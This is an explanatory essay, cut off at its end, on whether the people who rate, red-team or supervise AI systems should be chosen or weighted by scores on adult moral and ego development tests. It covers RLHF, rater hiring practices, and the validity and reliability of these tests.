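# Should the people who oversee AI be selected or weighted by measured judgment maturity?

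## What does it mean to select or weight AI overseers by judgment maturity?

Companies that build AI systems rely on overseers, people who judge a system's behaviour in order to shape or check it. Some compare a chatbot's answers, some attack a model to find its faults, and some watch a system while it does real work. When developers turn these judgments into training data, they commonly give each hired person's opinion equal weight. Some researchers object and would give more weight to people whose judgment is more mature (the Vertical Moral Growth scheme is one example).

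Judgment maturity here means how complex, principled or self-critical a person's reasoning is. Psychologists have built tests meant to measure it, which assign adults to developmental stages. These stages are ways of reasoning that supposedly follow a fixed order, each building on the one before. An AI developer could use the scores to decide whom to hire as overseers, or could hire people regardless of score and give more weight to the judgments of high scorers.

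### Three jobs

A rater labels, scores or compares AI outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the screen OpenAI's raters used. In one task, the rater sees a request to summarise a news article and several attempts by the model. The rater scores each attempt from 1 to 7, answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gives harmful advice or denigrates a protected class, and then ranks the attempts from best to worst. OpenAI gave its raters long written guidance, including rules for when a much more helpful answer may be rated above a slightly more truthful one. It asked them to use their best judgment on the hard trade-offs.

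Red-teamers try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic set up this job. The worker chats with the model, tries to get a harmful reply from it, and at every turn picks the more harmful of two replies.

A live supervisor reviews, approves or overrides the decisions of an AI system in use. One example is a physician in Utah who reads an acne prescription that an AI has drafted and decides whether the patient gets it.

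Bad judgment does different harm in each job. A live supervisor's mistake affects one patient immediately. A poor red-teamer leaves a flaw undetected. One rater's mistake matters little among many thousands of data points, but if many raters make the same mistake, the model learns it and repeats it to every user.

### From ratings to model behaviour

The usual route from raters to model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

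1. Raters rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where more than one rater has judged the same output, the developers combine the judgments, for instance by majority rule.
3. From the rankings the developers train a reward model, a second system that can give any output a score.
4. They then adjust the original model so that it produces outputs with higher scores.

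The arithmetic of the third step matters for everything that follows. In OpenAI's 2022 project a rater ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. Call the reward model's scores for two outputs r(A) and r(B). Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible under this rule:

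probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, about 73% of choices should favour it, and if A scores two points higher, about 88% should. In the fourth step, OpenAI's model answered some 31,000 prompts that no human had labelled for this purpose. The reward model scored the answers, and training pushed OpenAI's model towards answers that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

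The formula does not take into account who the rater was. The reward model learns what a member of the hired pool tends to prefer, and in this project the pool was about 40 contractors. Anthropic's team likewise gave equal weight to every comparison it kept, so people who produced more comparisons had more influence. That influence was already very unequal: Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of their early data.

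AI systems now supply much of the feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, people write principles and a language model uses them to compare outputs. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about their training, finds that developers increasingly rely on such model-generated data. Coyne notes that this data costs far less than human ratings and does about as well on benchmarks, or better. According to the Anthropic documents Chalkidis quotes, data workers still pick preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria and probe for safety weaknesses.

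A newer kind of work is writing the marking scheme. A computer can check whether code runs, but no automatic test settles whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies pay professionals to define good work in their field. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a woman who goes by Katya and joined several hundred people on such a project. They invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. If a machine then applies such a list to thousands of answers, one person's judgment affects many more answers than a single rating would.

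### How developers choose overseers

The two best-documented hiring schemes both date from 2022 and define a good rater differently. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify offensive speech. The researchers chose by overall impression, with soft cut-offs at 75% agreement and a score of 6. Ouyang and colleagues report that the screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less often than a second group from the same vendors that had not taken the test (77.3%). However, OpenAI's aim was to find people who were good at identifying harmful content, not to build a unanimous team.

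Anthropic selected its raters without considering how often they agreed with its researchers. The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the AI would also be better judges of its replies, so they read samples of the most prolific workers' dialogues and kept the people whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. This is the closest precedent for selection by judgment maturity, because the researchers assumed that a quality of mind they saw in people's writing would carry over to a different task. Whether it did is unclear. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which the team called poor, but the team did not report how workers with duller dialogues would have done, and a rater who disagrees with a researcher is not always wrong. In Coyne's reading, OpenAI treated raters as an extension of the designers,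 while Anthropic treated them as an independent source of evidence. Coyne adds a third conception, the rater as a representative of the public.

The companies disclosed less about their raters after 2022. Chalkidis found no information on how OpenAI hired or prepared raters for GPT-4 and its successors. Google mentioned diversity of age, gender and ethnicity for "certain" projects, and Anthropic wrote that it leaves engaging and managing workers to data-work platforms.

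Mercor, a start-up that sells training data and has counted OpenAI and Anthropic among its clients, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or a little over $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees among those who do the better-paid work of this kind. Katya got in through an interview with an AI named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her CV, followed by a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her laptop. Her second project involved rating real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, and its induction call began 45 minutes after she was due to sign. This procedure can check the credentials that Mercor advertises, but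 it gives little idea of how someone reasons about a case their training did not cover.

People who supervise deployed AI often hold a professional licence. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan. For the first 100 patients, two licensed physicians independently review every prescription and must approve it before the patient receives it. The AI then prescribes directly, up to a total of 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. Finally, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians.

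The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), to which the state's licensing division is a party, relaxes certain rules for twelve months and expressly withholds any endorsement of the product. The published plan uses the physician's licence as a threshold and doesn't distinguish between more and less skilled physicians who hold one. These physicians approve the AI's decisions and also supply the standard for the 95% test. If they shared a bad prescribing habit, an AI could fail the test for not sharing it.

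### Selection and weighting

Suppose five raters take a maturity test scored from 0 to 100 and then compare two answers. Selection would count only the judgments of raters who scored above a cut-off, while weighting would count all five but give higher scorers more influence.

| Rater | Test score | Prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A |
| 2 | 35 | A |
| 3 | 40 | A |
| 4 | 60 | B |
| 5 | 70 | B |

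With equal votes, A wins by three to two. With a cut-off at 50, only the last two raters remain, and B wins unanimously. If each vote counts in proportion to the rater's score, B wins by 130 points to 105, or 55% to 45%. Both schemes reverse the result, but a reward model would learn from the cut-off that everybody prefers B, and from weighting that opinion is divided and leans slightly to B.

The two schemes also require different things of the test. For a cut-off at 50, the test has to sort people correctly around 50, but it makes no difference whether a 70 is really better than a 60. Proportional weights rely on every point of the scale, because they assume that the judgment of someone with 70 points is worth exactly twice that of someone with 35. Weighting therefore requires more of the measurement, even though it may look like the gentler policy. It also can't be used where one supervisor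 decides alone, since the only choice there is whom to appoint.

### What a test score would have to do

Psychologists have standard terms for the ways a test can fail, and an example helps to tell them apart. A company might give 200 raters a maturity test, then slip 100 dangerous answers into their work over the next month and count how many each person catches.

The company compares the two lists of numbers by computing a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two sets of numbers rise together in a perfect straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relationship, and at −1, one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. A result of 0.3 would be a modest relationship. If both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, a rater in the top half on the test would have about a 60% chance of being in the top half at catching dangerous answers, compared with 50% by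 chance.

The 0.3 is the test's predictive validity, meaning how well scores predict performance on a given task. It applies only to that task, so a test that identifies people who are good at spotting dangerous medical advice may be useless for finding good red-teamers.

Reliability is how consistently the test scores the same person across different questions, scorers and occasions. If the raters resit the test a month later and rank in a quite different order, the first result was mostly luck. Low reliability also makes the scores worse at predicting performance. When half the variation in scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 between maturity and performance shows up as about 0.28.

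Incremental validity is how much the test improves prediction beyond cheaper or better-known measures. Suppose the company already uses a ten-minute reading test that also correlates at 0.3 with catching dangerous answers, and the two tests correlate at 0.5 with each other. Using both raises the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.35. That gain may not justify an hour of everyone's time, even if the maturity test measures something real.

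A test has measurement invariance if equal scores mean the same thing in different groups. Suppose raters in Manila and Ohio catch equally many dangerous answers, but those in Manila score ten points lower because the test gives higher scores for an American way of talking about oneself. A single cut-off will then exclude good raters in Manila and keep worse ones in Ohio. This is a practical concern because OpenAI has used raters of several nationalities. Of the 19 who answered a survey for the 2022 project, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

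### The case for unequal influence

Raters often disagree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, found that two raters chose the same summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Averaging works well here because it cancels out mistakes that raters make independently.

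Counting raters equally cannot cancel a weakness that most of them share. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred replies containing broken web links, which anyone could have discovered by clicking. According to 凤凰网, this kind of rating led to chatbots that were very good at sounding clever but too unreliable to be of much use. Under equal counting, a rater who stops to ask how a fluent answer might be wrong, or whom it might hurt, is outvoted, and hiring more raters of the usual kind makes this more certain. RLHF then builds the majority's blind spot into the model. If people differ in how well they reason, and a test can detect the difference, then counting everyone equally discards information about whose judgment deserves trust.

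Advocates can add that other ways of choosing overseers also have gaps. A developer that hires people for agreeing with its researchers will get judgments that repeat the researchers' opinions. It can use questions with known answers to find people who are good at catching false statements, but nobody has an answer key for how a chatbot should advise someone on a dying parent's care or a contested political question. A test that scored people's reasoning regardless of their conclusions would be most useful for questions like these.

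The argument is good, but it depends on the factual premise that people who reason in more complex or principled ways on a test also judge AI behaviour better. Anthropic's researchers acted on a similar hunch in 2022 without testing it. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried excluding the workers with the lowest agreement rates and found that it did not help, which is a small reason for caution about filtering raters at all. But agreement differs from maturity, so a maturity test might still help.

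## What do tests of adult developmental stage measure?

Most tests of adult developmental stage descend from the work of Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described how children's thinking changes in kind as they grow up. From the 1950s on, American psychologists looked for similar changes in adolescents and adults. Four of these lines of research have tests that an AI developer could give to overseers. Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral reasoning, Jane Loevinger studied personality, Robert Kegan studied how people understand themselves and others, and Michael Commons and Theo Dawson studied the complexity of arguments on any subject.

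### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas and asked them to explain their decisions. In the best-known one, a man named Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. He has tried every other way to get a drug that might save her, and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg sorted the reasons people gave into six stages. The table illustrates each stage with a reason for stealing the drug.

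| Stage | What makes an act right | Why Heinz should steal the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying and avoiding punishment | He will get into trouble if he lets her die |
| 2 | Serving one's interests, trading favours | He needs her, and she would do the same for him |
| 3 | Being good to the people one is close to | A loving husband would do it |
| 4 | Upholding law and duty | Marriage gave him a duty to protect her, though he must accept his punishment |
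| 5 | Respecting rights and agreements that serve everyone | Property laws exist to protect people, and her right to live comes before the chemist's profit |
| 6 | Following principles anyone could accept from any position | People who didn't know whether they would be Heinz, the chemist or the patient would agree to put life first |

People who oppose the theft can be at any stage too. "He'll go to prison" is a Stage 1 reason, while a Stage 4 reasoner might say that nobody could rely on the law if desperate people ignored it. At Stages 5 and 6, which make up postconventional reasoning, people judge by principles that could be used to justify or criticise a society's rules.

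In the Moral Judgment Interview, an interviewer presents several dilemmas and keeps asking why. A scorer then scores the transcript using a manual. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes the 1987 scoring system as having four layers, each of which holds some part of the content constant. The scorer sets aside what the person is arguing for and which value they appeal to, and matches the abstract form of argument that remains to a stage. The results across the interview give a main stage and sometimes a secondary one.

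Kohlberg borrowed Stage 6 from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked readers to imagine people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. This made the sequence an ethical theory as well as a psychological one, because it now included an argument for why higher stages are better. Kohlberg had defined the whole sequence by reference to Stage 6, but interviewers rarely found anyone at that stage in any country.

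### Scoring moral reasoning by questionnaire

James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 1970s as a quicker alternative to Kohlberg's interviews. According to Thoma (2023), all the test's original stories came from Kohlberg's work, and Rest distilled its statements from answers people had given in those interviews. Kohlberg teased the researchers that getting moral development out of a multiple-choice test was like turning lead into gold.

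The current version, the DIT-2, has five stories. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) includes one of them, about a man in a famine-stricken Indian village who thinks of stealing food from a rich hoarder. Respondents first say how strongly they favour taking the food. They then rate twelve questions for importance, from 1 (great) to 5 (none), and rank the four most important. One question is whether the community's laws should be upheld, which fits Stage 4. Another is whether a loving father would naturally steal for his family, which fits Stage 3. A third, "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?", is postconventional. The list also contains a meaningless question, "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?", and anyone who ranks it highly is probably choosing questions because they sound learned.

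The traditional P score uses only the rankings. A postconventional question earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth. Other questions earn nothing. Suppose someone puts the values behind social cooperation first, the community's laws second, the total good that stealing would bring third and the father's love fourth. The first and third choices are postconventional, so this story earns 6 points out of 10. The full test might go like this:

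| Story | Ranks of the postconventional choices | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | 1st and 3rd | 6 |
| Reporter | 2nd | 3 |
| School board | 1st and 4th | 5 |
| Cancer | 1st | 4 |
| Demonstration | 3rd and 4th | 3 |
| Total | | 21 of 50 |

Twenty-one points out of 50 is 42%, so the P score is 42. For comparison, when Rest and colleagues gave the original six-story test to American students, ninth graders averaged 23, final-year undergraduates 34, and graduate and professional students 54.

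The P score ignores how people treat the less advanced reasons. Two people can both score 42 although one of them also thinks that personal loyalty is a very good reason to steal and the other rejects it. The newer N2 score, which Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) introduced in *Alchemy and Beyond*, captures this difference by using the ratings as well:

N2 = P + 3 × (average importance of Stage 5–6 questions − average importance of Stage 2–3 questions) / spread of the person's ratings on those questions

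Higher numbers on this scale mean greater importance, so a wider gap raises the score. The researchers then rescale the result to have the same average and spread as P. The idea came from a study of dental students, who ranked postconventional questions higher and dismissed simplistic ones more firmly after taking an ethics course.

Rest and colleagues tried dozens of formulas and chose N2 because its scores best fit the results their theory predicted, such as rising with education and after ethics teaching, and correlating with support for civil liberties. This is a reasonable way to improve a test if the theory is right. However, the correlations they used to choose the formula are weaker evidence for the theory than correlations found afterwards.

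Rest's team also thought the questionnaire had one advantage over the interview, because people often recognise a good argument that they couldn't have produced, and they have little access to how their own minds work. The team points out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. In AI feedback, a rater choosing between two finished answers is doing something like the DIT, while one who has to write out what a good answer requires is doing something closer to the interview.

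### Loevinger's sentence completions

Loevinger studied something broader than moral reasoning. She used "ego development" to mean growth in impulse control, how people relate to others, what they think about and how complexly they think, which she considered aspects of one process. Her Sentence Completion Test (WUSCT) has 36 unfinished sentences. *Sentence completion assessments for ego development, meaning-making, and wisdom maturity, including STAGES* (Murray, 2017) gives "Rules are…" and "My mother and I…" as examples. Test takers are told only to complete the sentences, so they have no right answer to aim for.

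A trained scorer compares each completion with a manual of thousands of real ones, sorted by level. The levels, from E2 to E9, are Impulsive, Self-Protective, Conformist, Self-Aware, Conscientious, Individualistic, Autonomous and Integrated. In a made-up example, one person completes "Rules are…" with "a pain, but you get in trouble if you break them", which treats a rule as an obstacle and looks Self-Protective. Another writes "necessary for living together, though I try to ask whom they help and whom they hurt". This answer gives rules a purpose and judges them by the writer's own standard, so it would probably score Conscientious or above.

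The scorer combines all 36 item levels into one overall stage, either by adding them up or by applying rules about how many answers must reach a given level. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* (Madl and Cook-Greuter, 2026) used a collection of 43,933 scored completions, of which 86.4% fell into the three levels from Conformist to Conscientious. A company that wanted to rank its raters finely would therefore have to rely on rather small differences between people in the middle.

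Susanne Cook-Greuter revised Loevinger's system and added stages at the top. Hand scoring is slow and expensive, but Madl and Cook-Greuter's program gave the same overall stage as Cook-Greuter herself for 86.1% of 851 people. They share the field's usual view that such tests score structure and not content. Yet one rubric in their program gives a sentence completion 1 to 3 points if its motive is mainly money, status or other external reward, and 7 to 10 if the writer seems to act from compassion or universal principles. That is hard to describe as scoring structure alone, because it builds in a view about which motives are more mature. Many people would agree with that view, but a rater motivated mainly by money or status might still be very good at finding errors.

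### Kegan's subject and object

In Kegan's theory, people develop when what was "subject" for them becomes "object." Something is subject when a person sees the world through it without noticing, and object when the person can look at it, describe it and decide what to do about it. For example, a child may have feelings long before being able to talk about them.

Kegan described five stages, or orders of mind, and most discussion of adults concerns the last three. Suppose an employee's boss criticises a report.

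- At stage 3, other people's expectations are subject. The employee feels that the report must be bad because the boss is disappointed.
- At stage 4, these expectations have become object. The employee takes the criticism seriously but judges it by a personal standard of good work.
- At stage 5, that personal standard becomes object as well. The employee can see where it came from and what it leaves out, and may use the disagreement to revise it.

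The Subject-Object Interview usually begins with a set of cards bearing words such as "angry", "success" and "torn". The interviewee notes recent experiences that fit the words and chooses some to discuss. The interviewer keeps asking why the experience mattered, what was at stake and what the worst part was, until the person can explain no further. Scorers then look in the transcript for passages that show how the person makes sense of the experience. They can place someone at a stage or at one of four steps between two stages. For example, an employee who mostly depends on the boss's view but has begun to form a separate standard would fall between stages 3 and 4.

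A scorer can learn almost nothing from a bare statement like "I disagreed with my boss", because a person might disagree out of loyalty to colleagues (stage 3) or because of a considered standard (stage 4). This is why the method needs a skilled interviewer, and why Murray calls it particularly labour-intensive both to give and to score.

### Hierarchical complexity

Commons tried to define stages without referring to morality or the self. In his model, a task is one order more complex than another if it organises two or more tasks of the lower order in a way that isn't arbitrary. For example, working out 3 × (4 + 2) requires a person to coordinate adding and multiplying, since doing them in the wrong order gives a wrong answer. The same definition can apply to arguments, in which a person coordinates ideas instead of arithmetic operations.

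Dawson's Lectical Assessment System (LAS) applies a similar principle to texts. It builds on a scale by the psychologist Kurt Fischer. Dawson's organisation, Lectica, says that adults typically perform at levels 10 and 11. Its examples come from another of Kohlberg's dilemmas, in which a father promises his son Joe that he can go to camp if he saves the money, but then breaks the promise.

- A level 10 answer links ideas in a line. Joe has a right to go because his father set a condition and Joe met it.
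- A level 11 answer connects several aspects at once. Keeping the commitment and going to camp together help Joe to grow psychologically, emotionally and spiritually.
- A level 12 answer finds a principle that organises whole systems. Contracts express mutual trust, and mutual trust coordinates human relations.

All three answers favour the boy. Lectica warns that none of them would be evidence of a level by itself, because a scorer has to see the larger argument around an idea. Reports usually give four-digit scores. Level 11 runs from 1100 to 1199, and each quarter of a level has its own label. People once did the scoring, but a computer now does all of it using a dictionary that Lectica updates after every assessment, so old scores can shift slightly.

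Lectica's *Measurement* compares the LAS to a thermometer, which works on any substance. If the comparison held, the LAS could assess reasoning about medical advice, software and politics on a single scale, which would make it the most attractive of these instruments for AI oversight. But a thermometer doesn't depend on vocabulary, whereas a scoring program that uses a dictionary may not reliably distinguish a complex argument from a simple one written in educated language.

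### What a score says about a judgment

None of these procedures checks whether the person reached the right conclusion. On the DIT, a person's answer about whether the man should take the food doesn't affect the P score. Kohlberg's scorers deliberately set the decision aside. The WUSCT scores how people present themselves and their world, the Subject-Object Interview scores how they make sense of their experiences, and the LAS scores how they put an argument together.

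Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take twice the maximum dose of a painkiller. One rater rejects the answer because the leaflet says never to exceed the dose. A second approves it after a long discussion of patient autonomy, medical paternalism and how rules should serve those they protect. The second rater would probably score higher on most of these tests, but the first made the better judgment, which required only knowing the maximum dose.

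The tests may still measure something useful. People who notice more considerations are more likely to notice the one that matters, and Kohlberg and Rest both believed that later forms of moral reasoning were more adequate. But finding out whether high scorers also make better decisions in real work requires empirical evidence, which the scoring rules don't provide.

Abstraction by itself is a poor guide to quality. In STAGES, Terri O'Fallon's test derived from Loevinger's, scorers ask whether a sentence deals with concrete things, abstract ideas or awareness itself, whether it concerns individuals or groups, and how active or receptive its outlook is. *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences* (Bronlet, 2025) gives "She followed the rules" as an example of the concrete category and "Reality is shaped by our perceptions" as an example of the awareness category. The second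 sentence is more abstract but isn't more likely to be true, and an overseer who reads a hundred chatbot answers a day may benefit more from attention to concrete things.

The relevance of a test score also depends on the kind of moral problem. Rest and colleagues separate macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation among strangers, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. They consider Kohlbergian theory more useful for macromorality. A DIT score may therefore have some bearing on how a rater thinks about a chatbot's answer on free speech, but there is less reason to expect it to help when a user asks how to apologise to a sister.

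### Do the tests measure one thing?

The best evidence for a common dimension is Dawson's *A comparison of three developmental stage scoring systems* (2002), which analyzed interviews with 209 people aged 5 to 86. Different teams scored the interviews about moral dilemmas with Kohlberg's system, those about the good life with Cheryl Armon's, and those about good education with Commons's. Although the topics and scoring rules differed, in her statistical model all three systems appeared to measure the same underlying variable.

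The age range partly explains this striking result. A sixty-year-old will outscore a six-year-old on almost any test of thinking, so different tests will agree well across such a sample. They could agree much less about forty university graduates applying for the same job, which is the comparison an AI company would need to make.

Lectica has since lined up its levels with those of other systems. Part of its table reads:

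| Lectical level | Kohlberg | Kegan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stage 3 | 3rd order |
| 11 | Stage 4 | 4th order |
| 12 | Stage 5 | 5th order |

The alignment is a claim about how the stages correspond in theory and on average, so a person who scores 1150 on the LAS may not be at Kegan's fourth order when tested. Lectica leaves out sentence-completion tests because, it says, research has shown that they measure a different dimension from the tests in Piaget's tradition, but it doesn't identify the studies.

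Murray, who has developed software for scoring sentence completions, takes nearly the opposite view. He finds substantial overlap between Loevinger's theory and Kegan's and sees general agreement across stage theories. He also cites statistical analyses in which the answers to Loevinger's test mostly reflect a single factor. But those analyses only show that answers to the test's 36 sentences correlate with one another. The test could still measure something different from the LAS, just as the items on a good vocabulary test correlate with one another without measuring arithmetic.

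Even tests based on the same theory can measure different things. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) contrasts the DIT with Georg Lind's Moral Judgment Test. Both derive from Kohlberg's theory, but Lind's test measures how consistently people apply the same moral value across dilemmas rather than which stage they have reached. Rest and colleagues report that the DIT correlates with Kohlberg's interview and, less strongly, with other developmental measures.

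Most plausibly, the interview systems all measure a broad dimension of complexity, at least across the whole lifespan, and the WUSCT also measures a good deal of personality and self-description. If so, "judgment maturity" is a loose name for a group of related tests. A developer would have to choose a particular test, and evidence for one wouldn't automatically support another.

### Does adult development come in stages?

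Kohlberg thought that people develop through stages in a fixed order, without skipping any or going back. He had some support from Anne Colby and colleagues, who followed people over many years and reported in 1983 that their progress fitted this pattern.

Rest abandoned the staircase model of development. He thought that most people use several kinds of reasoning at once and that, as they develop, they use the higher ones more often and the lower ones less. Rest and colleagues add that the mixture depends on the kind of dilemma, how familiar it is and what other people are saying about it. The developmental psychologist Robert Siegler compared the process to overlapping waves. Fischer, whose scale underlies the LAS, also held that nobody can state a person's skill level without specifying the situation, and that support such as prompts or practice can raise it.

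A study of Croatian medical students gives mixed evidence on the claim that people do not return to earlier stages. Hren, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, gave 136 students the DIT-2 in their second year and again one or two years later. Students who had mainly used postconventional reasoning scored lower on it the second time, while the others scored higher, and the overall average hardly changed. The researchers attributed the decline to the strict hierarchy of clinical training. Chance could produce much of this pattern, because people who score unusually high or low on an imperfect test tend to score closer to the average when they retake it. However, the researchers also compared students from all six years at one time. Postconventional scores were highest in the third year, just before mainly clinical teaching begins, and lower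 afterwards. That fits a real decline somewhat better, although it compares different people.

If adults don't develop in distinct stages, a result like "stage 4" describes where most of a person's answers fell on a particular day and set of problems. Someone might reason at a high level about a famine and at a lower one about a chatbot's tax advice. A company that hired only people at stage 4 or above would then be dividing a gradual range at a point with no special significance in the theory.

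Weighting people in proportion to their scores works no better. Someone with a P score of 42 gave postconventional questions twice as many ranking points as someone with a score of 21, but this does not mean their reasoning is twice as mature.

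## How consistently do the tests score the same person, and can they be faked?

A company that tests an overseer once and acts on the result needs three kinds of consistency, and a test can be strong in one and weak in another. Internal consistency is how closely a person's answers to different items agree. Psychologists usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and rises when a test has more items or when the items correlate more strongly. Scorer agreement is how often two people give the same answers the same score. Retest stability is how closely a person's scores match when they take the test twice.

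### The established tests

Most studies of Loevinger's Sentence Completion Test (WUSCT) report an alpha of 0.90 or higher, according to Murray. Alpha can be this high even when a person's answers vary in level, and theorists expect a healthy adult's answers to range over three or four levels. On a test with 36 items, an average correlation of only 0.20 between items is enough to produce an alpha of 0.90. Because the test's consistency comes from combining many weakly correlated items, shortening the test lowers alpha. If a company used only 20 of the sentences, alpha would drop to about 0.83.

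The figures for scorer agreement are less clear. Murray quotes a review in which scorers agreed exactly on about 85% of items, but then treats this as agreement about people's overall stage. For single sentences, he cites Loevinger's own early work, where agreement averaged 77% and ranged from 60% to 86% depending on the sentence. Disagreement about one sentence can change a person's overall stage. In a simplified version of the usual scoring rule, a person reaches a high stage by giving at least four answers at that level or above, so two scorers who disagree on whether a fourth answer qualifies will put the person at different stages.

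Murray gives a retest correlation of about 0.80. Few researchers have retested people after a short interval, because it is inconvenient for the test taker and slow for the scorer. Loevinger also warned that people resent frequent testing, which makes their later answers less informative.

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) needs no human scorer, so only its internal consistency and retest reliability matter. *About the DIT*, a page by the test's own researchers at the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, reports an alpha in the upper 0.70s or low 0.80s and about the same retest reliability. In an outside review, *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) examined 20 studies of ways to measure life-and-death moral decisions, with the selection of soldiers and medical staff in mind. They judged the DIT psychometrically sound but too narrow to be a gold standard.

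A shorter version has three stories with eight multiple-choice questions each. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, cite alphas of 0.74 to 0.79 from earlier studies and found 0.76 among 337 American students. Their team includes Hyemin Han, who has also published work validating this version. The researchers excluded 251 of the 588 students who finished the survey, some for failing an attention check or answering too fast and others for giving long runs of identical answers. The 0.76 therefore describes people who were paying attention, and a company that tests workers at home can't assume that all of them will be.

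The reliability figures for the Lectical Assessment System (LAS) come from its developer, Dawson. *The LAS* reports alphas consistently above 0.90, and of 0.95 or more since 2009. It also reports that human scorers agreed to within a quarter of a level 85% of the time. A quarter of a level is a large step, because *Identifying within-level differences in leadership decision making* (Dawson and Heikkinen, 2009) acknowledges that most adults fall within a range of six or seven such steps. The system can separate people at opposite ends of that range, but is much less dependable for people with similar scores.

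As in Dawson's comparison of three scoring systems, the alphas are high partly because the samples ranged from young children to old people. If scores in such a sample are spread twice as widely as those of a company's applicants, a reliability of 0.95 in the sample would correspond to only 0.80 among the applicants.

Evidence on the Subject-Object Interview is thinner. *Modification and development of Japanese version of subject-object interview* describes a trial with 18 participants and three scorers. The scorers could generally apply the usual standard to the answers, but the researchers had difficulty with both interviewing and scoring. Eighteen people are too few to estimate reliability precisely. Even if two scorers' results had correlated at 0.80, the true figure could have been from about 0.53 to 0.92.

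Researchers disagree about whether the field's testing standards are high enough. Stein and Heikkinen, in *Models, Metrics, and Measurement in Developmental Psychology*, found a "conspicuous lack of psychometric rigor" behind some of the most popular approaches. Torbert and Livne-Tarandach, in *Reliability and Validity Tests of the Harthill Leadership Development Profile*, rejected this criticism of the Harthill profile, a workplace test descended from the WUSCT, and presented evidence in its defence. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, because Torbert and Livne-Tarandach were defending their own test and Heikkinen has also written with Dawson, who offers a competing one.

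### What the error means for one person

Lindsay and Mather, in *Developmental psychologists should care about measurement precision*, distinguish how well a test ranks people from how precisely it measures any one of them. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is the typical distance between a person's score and their true score, meaning the average they would get over many repetitions:

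standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a reliability of 0.90, like the WUSCT's alpha, a test's standard error is 0.32 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread across people. For the short DIT, with a reliability of 0.76, the standard error is 0.49 standard deviations.

Chen and colleagues cite studies in which students' DIT scores had a standard deviation of 12 to 15 points. With a standard deviation of 12 and a reliability of 0.76, the standard error is about 6 points, so a person who scores 42 could easily have a true score anywhere from 30 to 54. That range runs from well below to well above the average of about 45 in one large group of college students that Chen and colleagues cite. If a company weighted votes in proportion to scores, the same person's vote might count for 30 points on one day and 54 on another.

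Cut-offs cause trouble for people close to them. Suppose the company hires everyone who scores at least 50:

| True score | Chance of passing if reliability is 0.90 | Chance of passing if reliability is 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 21% | 30% |
| 44 | 6% | 15% |
| 38 | Under 0.1% | 2% |

The errors are symmetrical, so a person whose true score is 53 has a 21% or 30% chance of failing. Few people far below the cutoff will pass, but near it the test is not much better than chance.

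These calculations use alpha, which leaves out day-to-day changes in a person's score, but the WUSCT's retest correlation of 0.80 includes them. If a company gave the test to 200 raters, kept the top 50 and then tested all 200 again, only about 34 of those 50 would place in the top 50 again. Averaging two sittings would raise the reliability to about 0.89 but double the cost.

### A quick test with briefly trained scorers

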